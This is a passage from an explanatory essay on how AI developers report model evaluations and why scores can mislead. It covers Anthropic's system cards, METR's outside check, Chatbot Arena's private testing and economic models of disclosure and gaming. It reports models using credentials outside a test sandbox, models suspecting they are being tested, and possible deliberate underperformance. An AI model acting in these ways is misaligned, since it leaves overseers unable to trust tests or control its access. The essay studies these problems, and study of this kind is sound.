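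Mowshowitz agrees that the model is probably below CB-2, but objects that nobody outside Anthropic knows what result would have changed the decision. This is a serious weakness. If scores rise a little with each model and the developer has not stated a limit in advance, readers cannot tell whether it is applying the same standard each time.

A developer can want both a high and a low cyber score from the same model. Anthropic, for example, calls Mythos 5.2 its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering and reports that it rediscovered 89.6 per cent of 1,829 known software flaws, but also concludes that the model is below the company's higher cyber threshold. Both claims can be true, because finding a flaw is only one step in an attack.

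### An estimate of 1.88 and a threshold of 2

The research threshold is numerical, but the measurements did not settle whether the model had crossed it. Anthropic tracks its models on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. The 1.88 in the table is the ratio of the recent rate of improvement to the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.62 to 2.28. When Anthropic refitted the trend 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or higher. Mowshowitz argues that these figures cannot justify a confident claim that the ratio is below 2.

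He is right about the uncertainty, but the threshold concerns only the acceleration caused by AI. Anthropic could also be moving faster for other reasons, such as hiring more people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR attributes perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. A rough adjustment is then

acceleration due to AI = 1 + 0.8 × (total acceleration − 1)

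This lowers the estimate from 1.88 to 1.70, and the top of the interval from 2.28 to 2.02. On these assumptions, Anthropic was probably below the threshold but close to it. However, the 80 per cent share is METR's guess, and a higher share would bring the estimate closer to the threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had reached a similar total a few days earlier. METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, held about 15 interviews and studied data on unreleased models. They estimated that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

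Asking employees would have given a very different impression. Those using the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* These polls were informal, and staff finishing their own tasks faster does not mean the company develops models 12 times as fast.

METR also read the private version of a risk report that Anthropic had published in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall speedup could plausibly exceed 2. The public wording matched Anthropic's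 best guess but left out how close that guess was to 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considers it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The day after it released Mythos 5.2, Anthropic updated a filing for its planned stock-market listing and told investors that it had met the threshold. Its policy covers acceleration that it either observes or expects, and it based this decision on what it expected from future models. The card and the filing can therefore both be correct, but someone who read only the card's conclusion about Mythos 5.2 would have been misled about how near the company was to the threshold. In a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of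 METR went further and said that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

### When testers do not get the best out of a model

A test measures only what testers get a model to do. In the Mythos 5.2 biology exercises, teams had significant trouble with the software around the model. Anthropic says this trouble did not necessarily reflect the model's own ability. A determined group with several months to fix such problems might get much better results from the same model. Weak elicitation of this kind produces a negative inflation gap, meaning that the reported score understates the model's real competence.

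Reported scores can also overstate a model's competence, which is less dangerous for a safety decision than understating it. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released, so the results could exaggerate what the released model can do.

A model could also deliberately perform below its ability, in which case a low score would say little about what it can do.

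### The count of 194,955 benchmark questions

Tests can also miss a dangerous ability because nobody wrote questions about it. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared six public benchmarks with the list of capabilities and tendencies in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It reported that none of the 194,955 benchmark questions covered the abilities a model would need to escape human control.

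Gemini 2.5 Flash, an AI model, classified every question. It found none about evading human oversight, a model copying or modifying itself, or automated AI research. Only five questions concerned autonomy. To check the classifier, experts labelled 597 of the questions, and its labels agreed well with theirs.

That check is weak evidence that the zeros are correct. If the benchmarks contain almost no questions on evading oversight, the sample of 597 probably contained none, so the check could not show how well the classifier recognises them. The zeros are still believable, because nearly nine in ten of the questions came from two benchmarks, one made of exam questions and the other a test of social bias, and neither was likely to include questions on evading oversight.

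The choice of benchmarks limits the finding more. Prandi and colleagues left out coding tests because they considered them less relevant to safety, although coding is a large part of AI research. They also left out confidential evaluations by groups such as METR. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) repeats the count as if it covered "the entire public benchmark corpus", but it covered only six benchmarks.

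The count therefore shows that a developer cannot demonstrate safety by pointing to these popular benchmarks. At least one developer does test for loss of control, however, using the sandbox scenarios for Mythos 5.2. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of the research on such tests, found only weak support for loss-of-control scenarios. It attributes this to immature evaluation methods and warns against reading the weak support as a finding of low risk.

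A system card that covers only the released model can leave a similar gap. METR learned that Anthropic had finished training a newer internal model in September or October but had not yet released it. Anthropic's staff were already using the model for research, although customers could not misuse it because they did not have access.

### Models that suspect a test

An AI model may detect that it is being tested, as Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests. Suspicion of being evaluated appeared more often in the outputs of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 than in those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes the two models' behaviour in the real world harder to predict.

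Models' ability to recognise tests also makes the sandbox results harder to interpret. Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox, and most of the tasks had no solution inside it. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. Mythos 5.2 may be much better at respecting limits, or it may have realised more often that it was being watched. Opus 5.5 had almost the same rate, 3.3 per cent, and voiced suspicion less often, which is some evidence for a real improvement, though a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

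Repeating the same test would not show which of these explanations is right. Anthropic therefore also studies the model's internal workings and uses evidence from outside formal tests, including monitoring during training and transcripts of its staff's work with the model. The transcripts are especially useful because the model is less likely to treat ordinary work as a test, although such work rarely offers a chance to do something catastrophic.

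### A laboratory trial of help for novices

Reports can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. By 2025, leading models were beating experts on written biology tests, including tests of planning and troubleshooting laboratory work. This raised the fear that they could teach a beginner to make a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested that fear in a real laboratory.

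The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the best AI models of the time, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The three tasks in the core sequence were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus not known to cause disease. Staff judged the samples without knowing which group they came from.

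Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed the sequence. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27 per cent for the AI group and 12 per cent for the internet group.

In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, though a difference of that size could be due to chance. The AI group also got further through almost every task. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

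Written tests probably overstated how much the models helped, because they leave out the hands-on work and assume the user can spot a bad answer. The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences, which an expert might have noticed. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like.

The main result is imprecise because so few people finished. The 95 per cent confidence interval ranges from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. If AI truly doubled the odds of completing the sequence, a trial of this size would detect the effect only about a third of the time.

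Participants also had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the models. More practised users might have got more help. But the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and gave participants models without their usual safety filters, which made success easier than it would be for someone working in secret.

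The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, was one of the trial's funders and would presumably welcome a reassuring result. It had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design, and Hong and colleagues registered their main analysis before learning who was in which group. The greater problem is that the trial tested models from mid-2025. It is good evidence that those models did not give many beginners a virologist's skills, but it cannot show how much Mythos 5.2 would help someone, especially an expert. Hong and colleagues also warn against using the trial as a worst-case estimate.

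### What these reports can support

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research raised doubts about Claude Mythos Preview that apply to system cards generally. A developer can only score behaviour it can recognise as good or bad, so favourable scores support claims about tasks where it can tell the difference. They are much weaker evidence about work where even an expert would struggle to notice the model cutting corners.

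Some of Greenblatt's forecasts are moderate. According to Mowshowitz, he had predicted that AI would speed up development by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, well below METR's estimate.

Anthropic accepts part of the criticism. It says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that it has extended its alignment tests to longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations modelled on real incidents, but that the testing "still has limits". It also publishes some unfavourable results. The Opus 5.5 card reports that, without the safeguards Anthropic adds for customers, the model refused malicious requests in agent tests less often than any other model in the comparison.

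Such candour makes a card more believable, but checking its conclusions requires somebody outside the company to see the evidence.

### Who can check

METR's work at Anthropic is the most detailed outside check so far, and it depended on the company's consent. Anthropic invited METR and gave it free use of its models but no payment. METR could publish its own conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any confidential information. METR had the right to disclose these removals and say whether they mattered. In the main assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

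Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, admitted that withholding details makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but withholding the details leaves the public relying on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. This is still an improvement, because METR has less to gain from a low estimate.

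Government institutes do not depend on developers for money. The UK AI Security Institute, which taxpayers fund, tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. The institute publishes some of its findings, but it has no legal power to demand a model, so it needs the developer to cooperate.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, require access to a model, including its source code, and evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts it chooses to do so. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act protects trade secrets, so the public may see little of what the experts find.

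American states are turning to private auditors. Illinois has an audit law for AI developers, and California has a registry of AI auditors. A registry can keep out unqualified auditors, but it does not by itself stop a developer from hiring the most lenient registered one. In Gujarat, auditors reported far more truthfully under rules that, among other changes, stopped factories from choosing and paying their own auditors.

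The remaining checks are pledges by the developers. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to host outside evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. McCandlish says that METR's assessment was separate from this scheme but shows why such evaluators are useful. Because the pledges are voluntary, the developers can decide whom to admit, what to show them and what they may publish. If the evaluators work on METR's terms, the public will at least learn when a company has removed something important.

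Later that month, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce it in court, so a company could ignore its auditor's findings without breaking the law.

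## What makes a reporter reveal the true level, and an overseer look for it

A developer that lets outsiders test its models can still limit what the public learns from the tests. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied when people will reveal private information that no law requires them to disclose. Their basic result is more hopeful than the cases so far suggest.

### When silence gives a bad score away

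In separate papers in 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that sellers who can prove the quality of their product will do so even if it is mediocre. Suppose five AI developers run the same test on their models, which score 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Each developer can publish its true score or nothing, and wants buyers to think as highly of its model as possible.

If all five developers kept quiet, buyers would assume a score of 60, the average. The developers with 80 and 100 would therefore gain by publishing. Buyers would then know that a silent developer had 20, 40 or 60 and would assume 40, so the developer with 60 would publish too. The average of the remaining two is 30, so the developer with 40 would also publish. Buyers could then infer that the last silent developer scored 20. Economists call this *unravelling*.

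Unravelling happens only if buyers can verify a published score, publishing costs little, and buyers assume the worst of anyone who keeps quiet, which people don't always do. In a 2021 laboratory experiment, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that participants revealed good numbers and withheld poorer ones. Many recipients were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

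Buyers must also know that a score exists. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling stops early if a silent reporter might simply have nothing to report. Let p be the chance that a developer has taken the test. Buyers who see no score should then assume

[(1 − p) × 60 + p × (sum of hidden scores ÷ 5)] ÷ [(1 − p) + p × (number of hidden scores ÷ 5)]

A developer hides its score if it is below this figure.

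| Chance that a developer has a score | Scores that developers hide | What buyers assume about silence | Average published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 34 | 70 |
| 50% | 20 and 40 | 51 | 80 |
| 20% | 20 and 40 | 57 | 80 |

At 50 per cent, a developer that scored 20 can withhold its score and buyers will treat it as a 51, because they can't distinguish it from developers that never took the test. Buyers make the best guess they can and are right on average, but they still can't pick out the bad models. Making developers announce each test before they run it would restore the pressure to publish, because buyers would know which scores were missing.

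Reporters may also choose what kind of evidence to collect. Shishkin (2020) finds that when a reporter is unlikely to obtain evidence, the reporter does best with a pass-or-fail certificate, which reveals only whether the result is above some threshold. A true statement can be vague in the same way. Anthropic's public claim that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research was consistent with both an estimate of 1.1 times the previous pace and its actual estimate of just below 2.

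### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a website created in 2023, ranks AI models by public vote. Visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. The site converts the votes into a score that accounts for the strength of each model's opponents. A model that leads another by 17 points should win about 52 per cent of their contests.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of about 2 million of these contests. They found that developers could enter unreleased versions of a model under false names, see each one's score, and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 such variants shortly before it released its Llama 4 models in 2025, and Google tested 10 between January and March. According to the paper's conference version, the developer that tested 27 then published one model, which took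 second place. Readers of the ranking were in the position Dye described, since they saw one score and could not tell how many others existed.

Choosing the best of many scores raises the published one even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose each variant has the same true score μ, and its measured score is

μ + σ × z

where σ is the standard deviation of the measurement noise and z is a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The developer publishes the variant with the largest of 27 draws. If φ is the height of the bell curve and Φ(x) is the chance that one draw falls below x, the average of that largest draw is

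∫ x × 27 × φ(x) × Φ(x)<sup>26</sup> dx ≈ 2.0

The published score should therefore be about two standard deviations above the true one. A single variant has a 2.3 per cent chance of scoring that far above its true level by luck, but the chance that at least one of 27 will is 1 − 0.977<sup>27</sup>, or about 47 per cent.

One model in the study had a margin of error of about 21 points either way, which implies noise of about 11 points. The highest score among 27 equally good variants would then be about 22 points too high. This is a reporting gap, because each variant is measured honestly and the error comes from choosing the highest score.

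Singh and colleagues also tried this on the site by entering two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' margins of error overlap, so their scores do not really differ. That is correct, but a developer allowed to publish the higher of two such scores can turn random noise into a systematic advantage.

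LMArena also says that private testing helps developers find their best model, which is good for everyone. This is partly right too. If the variants' true scores vary as much as the noise does, with a standard deviation of 11 points each, the winner's measured score should be about 31 points above the average variant's. About half of that lead would be real and the rest luck. The share due to luck shrinks as the true differences between variants grow.

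The two sides disagree most about how much testing more variants raises the score. Singh and colleagues say in one place that testing 10 variants would add about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 would add about 50. LMArena objects that these figures come from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of variation, and estimates the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation supports LMArena. The noise from 3,000 votes has a standard deviation of about 6 points, and the best of 50 scores should be about 2.25 standard deviations too high, or about 14 points.

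LMArena adds that the bias disappears as people cast new votes after the release. It promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants at once, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. But if the site pools old and new votes, the score of a model chosen after 2,000 votes would still have half the bias when the site removed the label. Counting only the fresh votes would eliminate the bias.

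Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since several of the critics work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and LMArena was defending its own product. LMArena says its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer. Singh and colleagues saw no private tests by academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew they could test privately. But LMArena also says it has always published results only for publicly available models, and that rule is enough to create the bias, no matter which developers were allowed to test privately.

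Singh and colleagues recommend that the site permanently publish every score and limit each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time. Publishing every score matters more, because the best of three equally good variants would still score about 9 points too high, but readers who saw all three scores could allow for that.

Luck also can't explain the whole Llama 4 episode. According to a press report, *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the version that reached second place was tuned for conversation and differed slightly from the one available to users. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the Llama 4 "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks, which would mean that no single model earned all the scores.

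### Paying for only part of the job

Disclosing all the scores would not have helped the ministry in the opening example, because most of the error came from teachers neglecting untested skills. In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained this kind of neglect with a model of a worker who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure.

In a simplified version, a teacher puts effort a into tested skills and effort b into untested ones, and chooses both to maximise

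(m + α) × a + m × b − ½(a² + b²) − γab

Here m is the satisfaction the teacher gets from teaching anything well, α is a bonus for test results, and the remaining terms are the cost of effort. The number γ measures how much work on one task makes the other harder, for instance by using up the same lesson time. The solution is

a = [m + α − γm] ÷ (1 − γ²)

b = [m − γ(m + α)] ÷ (1 − γ²)

With m = 6, γ = 0.5 and no bonus, the teacher puts 4 units of effort into tested skills and 4 into untested ones. A bonus of 3 raises effort on tested skills to 8 and lowers it on untested skills to 2. The teacher works harder overall, so the bonus does harm only if a unit of effort on untested skills is worth more than twice a unit on tested ones. If γ were zero, the bonus would raise effort on tested skills from 6 to 9 and leave effort on untested skills at 6.

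The model therefore implies that an overseer can still use bonuses, but should make them smaller when the measured task competes for time with something valuable that nobody measures. In some cases a flat salary is best, even if the measure is perfectly accurate.

Singh and colleagues found something similar when they trained models on data from Chatbot Arena. Raising that data's share of the training mixture from 0 to 70 per cent increased a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the site's questions, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. It did little to improve performance on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

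### How higher stakes can make a score less informative

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that a test can reveal less about people when more depends on it. In the model, people differ in their *natural action*, which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and in their *gaming ability*, which is how easily they can improve on that action for show.

A simple version is

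score = natural level + s × gaming ability

where s stands for the stakes. If natural level has a standard deviation of N, gaming ability has one of G, and the two are unrelated, the share of the variation in scores that reflects natural level is

N² ÷ (N² + s²G²)

If N and G are equal, the share is 100 per cent when s is 0, 50 per cent when s is 1 and 20 per cent when s is 2. When s is 2, a high score is mostly evidence of skill at raising scores. If everyone were equally good at gaming, G would be zero and the ranking would stay the same however high the stakes, because every score would rise by the same amount.

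(In the full model, overseers also trust the score less as it becomes muddled, which weakens the temptation to game it somewhat.)

In Frankel and Kartik's model, letting more observers see people's actions can leave the existing observers less well informed, so putting a good measure to more uses can make it less useful to those who already rely on it. For example, if landlords and employers also start checking credit scores, people have more reason to manage their scores, and banks learn less from them. The National Assessment of Educational Progress would presumably lose some of its value to researchers if states began to base teachers' pay on its results.

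### One test for pupils and another for teachers

In *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives*, Neal (2013) argues that officials should stop using the same test to find out what pupils know and to judge their teachers.

Tracking pupils' progress and holding teachers accountable require different test designs. A test that tracks progress repeats some questions from year to year to keep the scores comparable. As the Shanker Institute's *So Many Purposes, So Few Tests* explains, those repeated questions let teachers coach pupils for the test once teachers' jobs depend on the scores.

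A test for judging teachers doesn't need to give scores that are comparable from year to year. Neal and Gadi Barlevy designed a scheme called Pay for Percentile, which uses new questions and formats each time and ranks each pupil only against pupils elsewhere who started the year at the same level. A pupil who scores higher than 70 per cent of them counts as 70 towards the teacher's average, and the teacher's bonus depends on that average. Since only rank matters, the scheme still works if a test turns out harder than last year's.

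Pupils would take a second, predictable test to track progress over time, with nothing at stake for teachers. Teachers would then have no reason to coach for that test, and unfamiliar formats would make it harder to coach for the test used to reward them. Teachers could still supply answers, so the test used for rewards would still need outside supervision. Using two tests also costs more, and unfamiliar formats may penalise pupils who know the material but not the question type.

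### What hidden tests can reward

Pay for Percentile relies on teachers not knowing what will be on the test. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues study how much such uncertainty can achieve in AI testing, where a developer may know of important skills that the evaluator has never thought of.

In their analysis, a developer chooses a model to maximise its score, while the evaluator wants it to do well on every task that matters to society. If the evaluator announces a fixed set of tasks, other tasks don't affect the score. They prove that no scoring rule can then guarantee the best outcome, because whatever tasks are published, the highest-scoring model could do badly on another task that matters a great deal. But a fixed test does no harm if practice on the published tasks happens to improve everything else too.

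If the evaluator draws one task at random from a private collection, the developer does best to prepare for each task in proportion to how likely it thinks that task is to be drawn. The evaluator can therefore encourage a skill it has no test for, as long as the developer believes the collection might include one.

How well this works depends on the developer's beliefs. Truong and colleagues prove that

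loss to society ≤ 4 × B × TV

The loss is how much worse the developer's model does than the best one it could have built, averaged over all tasks and weighted by importance. B is the largest difference that the choice of model can make on any one task. TV, the *total variation distance*, measures how far the developer's beliefs about the test are from the tasks' true importance. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities.

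Suppose four tasks matter equally, with a weight of 0.25 each, but the developer expects two of them with probability 0.3 each and the other two with probability 0.2 each. The total variation distance (TV) between the weights and these probabilities is ½ × (4 × 0.05) = 0.1, and the loss is at most 0.4B. Since the loss can never exceed B, the bound guarantees nothing once TV reaches 0.25. A developer confident that nobody will test for some danger has no reason to prepare for it.

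A score from one random task is also very noisy. Drawing k tasks reduces the variance of the score to about σ²/k, where σ² is the variance between tasks, but it shows the developer more of what the evaluator likes to ask. After t rounds the developer has seen kt tasks, and the bound becomes

loss ≤ 4 × B × kt ÷ (kt + number of possible tasks)

This assumes that the developer knows all the possible tasks and starts with correct beliefs about their importance. The guarantee provides no assurance once kt reaches a third of the number of possible tasks. The table gives an example with 10,000 possible tasks and task scores with a standard deviation of 30 points.

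| Tasks drawn per round | Typical error in the score | Rounds before the guarantee is empty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 points | 3,333 |
| 10 | 9.5 points | 333 |
| 100 | 3 points | 33 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | 3 |

The bound is a worst case, so a real developer might do much less harm than it allows. But an evaluator who ranks models weekly would have to choose between scores too noisy to separate good models and a test that developers may learn to predict within a year.

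Truong and colleagues suggest continually adding tasks for neglected skills, guided by users' complaints and reports of failures. In their simulation, based on results from an existing benchmark, the harm kept growing when the evaluator never corrected its selection of tasks, but rose and then fell when it did. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and rarely updating them, which they say is what many benchmarks do. The simulated developer behaves as the theory assumes, so the result illustrates the theory without testing it. They admit that updating is slow in practice. HELM, a well-known collection of benchmarks from Stanford, added only about 20 in five years.

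It is also hard to keep both the test questions and the model secret. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) points out that an evaluator normally has to send its questions to the developer's computers, where they may leak into later training. The evaluator could instead run the model on its own machines, but developers rarely hand over such expensive models. The paper proposes sending both the model and the questions, encrypted, to a sealed part of a computer that neither side can read.

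In a simulation of 13 benchmarks, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) found that keeping questions private narrowed the gap between scores and ability more on some benchmarks than on others, and tended to help less where models were weak at the main skill being tested.

### What published tests do better

Hiding what a test will cover can also stop people from preparing at all, as the economist Edward Lazear argued in 2006. Suppose a course has 10 topics, a test covers two of them, and a pupil gains 10 points of satisfaction for each tested topic they have learned. If the topics are secret, each has a 0.2 chance of coming up, so learning one brings 2 points on average. A pupil who loses 1 point of satisfaction from the effort of learning each topic will learn all 10. A pupil who loses 3 will learn none, but would have learned the two tested topics if the teacher had announced them.

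Published tests work better when people find learning hard or the reward is small, so a clear list of requirements may achieve more than a hidden test for struggling pupils or for factories with few engineers. Hidden tests work better for those who need little encouragement. This probably includes large AI developers, since a high ranking is worth a lot to them.

Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes. Because OpenAI's engineers could read the coding tests, they could show that some rejected correct work. Users of a private benchmark must trust whoever runs it. Truong, Wang and colleagues warn in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that companies which sell access or advice to the developers they rank may favour paying clients. They recommend keeping the questions private but publishing what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that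 it does, as the College Board does for the SAT. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) similarly recommends protected questions, open procedures and independent institutions.

That compromise protects against some abuses more than others. Outsiders could see that a test had too few safety questions, but not that a particular question was unfair.

It may also be possible to keep a test public and remove the advantage of preparing for it. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, start from the observation that a ranking keeps giving developers reasons to change how much they prepare. Suppose model A is slightly better than model B. If neither developer prepares for the test, B's developer can take the lead with a little preparation. A's developer then prepares more to regain the lead, and B's developer gives up. A's developer is now preparing more than it needs to, so it cuts back,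 which gives B's developer a reason to start again. They prove that in general, whatever the developers choose, at least one would want to change its choice.

Their remedy, which Zhang and Hardt had proposed in earlier work, is for the evaluator to train every model on the same practice data before the test. A little practice helps a model a lot, but further practice helps less and less, so a developer that has prepared in advance gains almost nothing. In one case study, after 3,000 steps of this training, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 more to change the ranking. Under the paper's assumptions, developers then stop preparing for the test, and the ranking matches the models' underlying quality.

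The case study appears to compare models of different sizes from one family, Qwen2.5, with obvious differences in quality. The theory treats quality as a single number, so it doesn't cover cases where one model is better at coding and another at safety. The evaluator must also be able to train the models, which developers of closed models may not allow. A customer who will use a model exactly as sold may care less about how well it would do after extra training.

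### Why an overseer may prefer not to know

All these designs assume that the overseer wants the truth. In an earlier paper also called *Strategic Evaluation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) drop that assumption. They treat society and the evaluator as separate parties, because the people who run a test may have aims of their own.

An overseer who can order a second measurement has to weigh what it would gain and lose. One way to write this down is

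gain from looking = p × (G − b + d × L) − c

Here p is the probability that the score is badly wrong, and c is the cost of checking it. If the score is wrong, the overseer gains G by correcting it but takes blame b for the bad news. If the overseer doesn't check, the problem may still come out some other way, with probability d, and the overseer then takes blame L for not having looked.

Suppose a check costs a ministry $100,000, the score has a 30 per cent chance of being badly wrong, and correcting it would be worth $1 million to the public. The check is worthwhile, since its expected benefit is $300,000. But if the ministry counts only $200,000 of the $1 million as its own benefit, and puts the blame it would face for a revealed error at $150,000, its expected gain before paying for the check is 0.3 × $50,000 = $15,000. That is less than the check costs, so the ministry won't pay for it.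 Now suppose journalists or researchers have a 50 per cent chance of exposing the error if the ministry ignores it, and the ministry would then suffer $800,000 worth of blame. Avoiding that risk raises the expected gain to 0.3 × ($50,000 + $400,000) = $135,000, which is more than the check costs, so the ministry checks.

The numbers are invented, but the terms correspond to the real cases. Madhya Pradesh's officials would have had to explain why the improvement they had taken credit for was false, so b was large. The state's school-management programme expanded although an experiment had found no benefit. G was large for the mathematics department at UC San Diego because its own staff had to teach the students whose grades had misled the university.

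Economists have studied the role of blame most closely in banking. Arnoud Boot and Anjan Thakor showed in a 1993 model that a regulator who wants a reputation for good supervision may keep a failing bank open too long, even without a bribe, because closing it would suggest that the regulator had supervised it badly.

Some of the best evidence comes from American banks that state and federal supervisors take turns examining on a fixed schedule. Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi reported in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) that federal supervisors downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state supervisors, under the same rules. Banks failed more often in states whose supervisors were more lenient than the federal ones. The researchers found no sign that supervisors were hoping for jobs at the banks. State supervisors seemed to give more weight to the local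 economy, which a tough rating might hurt, and some had fewer resources.

A platform that ranks products has a similar conflict. Chatbot Arena needs developers to supply new models, and visitors come partly to try them, so it could lose both if a rule annoyed the largest developers. Singh and colleagues suggest that some of the site's problems may have grown out of a series of concessions to large developers. But the platform also has a reason to be strict, because a ranking nobody believes is worth little. How strict it is probably depends on how easily users can tell that a ranking is wrong. Users noticed that Llama 4 was worse than its rank, but few people could notice a 20-point advantage.

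Paying overseers for each fault they find would encourage them to look, but also to exaggerate. An inspector whose budget depends on finding violations may treat trivial ones as serious. The colleges that did Gujarat's back-checks had no stake in whether a factory passed, so they had no reason to overlook faults or exaggerate them.

A law can also require testing, so that the people who would be blamed for the result don't decide whether it happens. The National Assessment of Educational Progress goes ahead whether or not a state's officials want to see the scores. The overseer also reports to the public, so the disclosure argument applies to it too. Because everyone knows the testing took place, officials can't hide a bad result by letting people assume that nobody measured anything.
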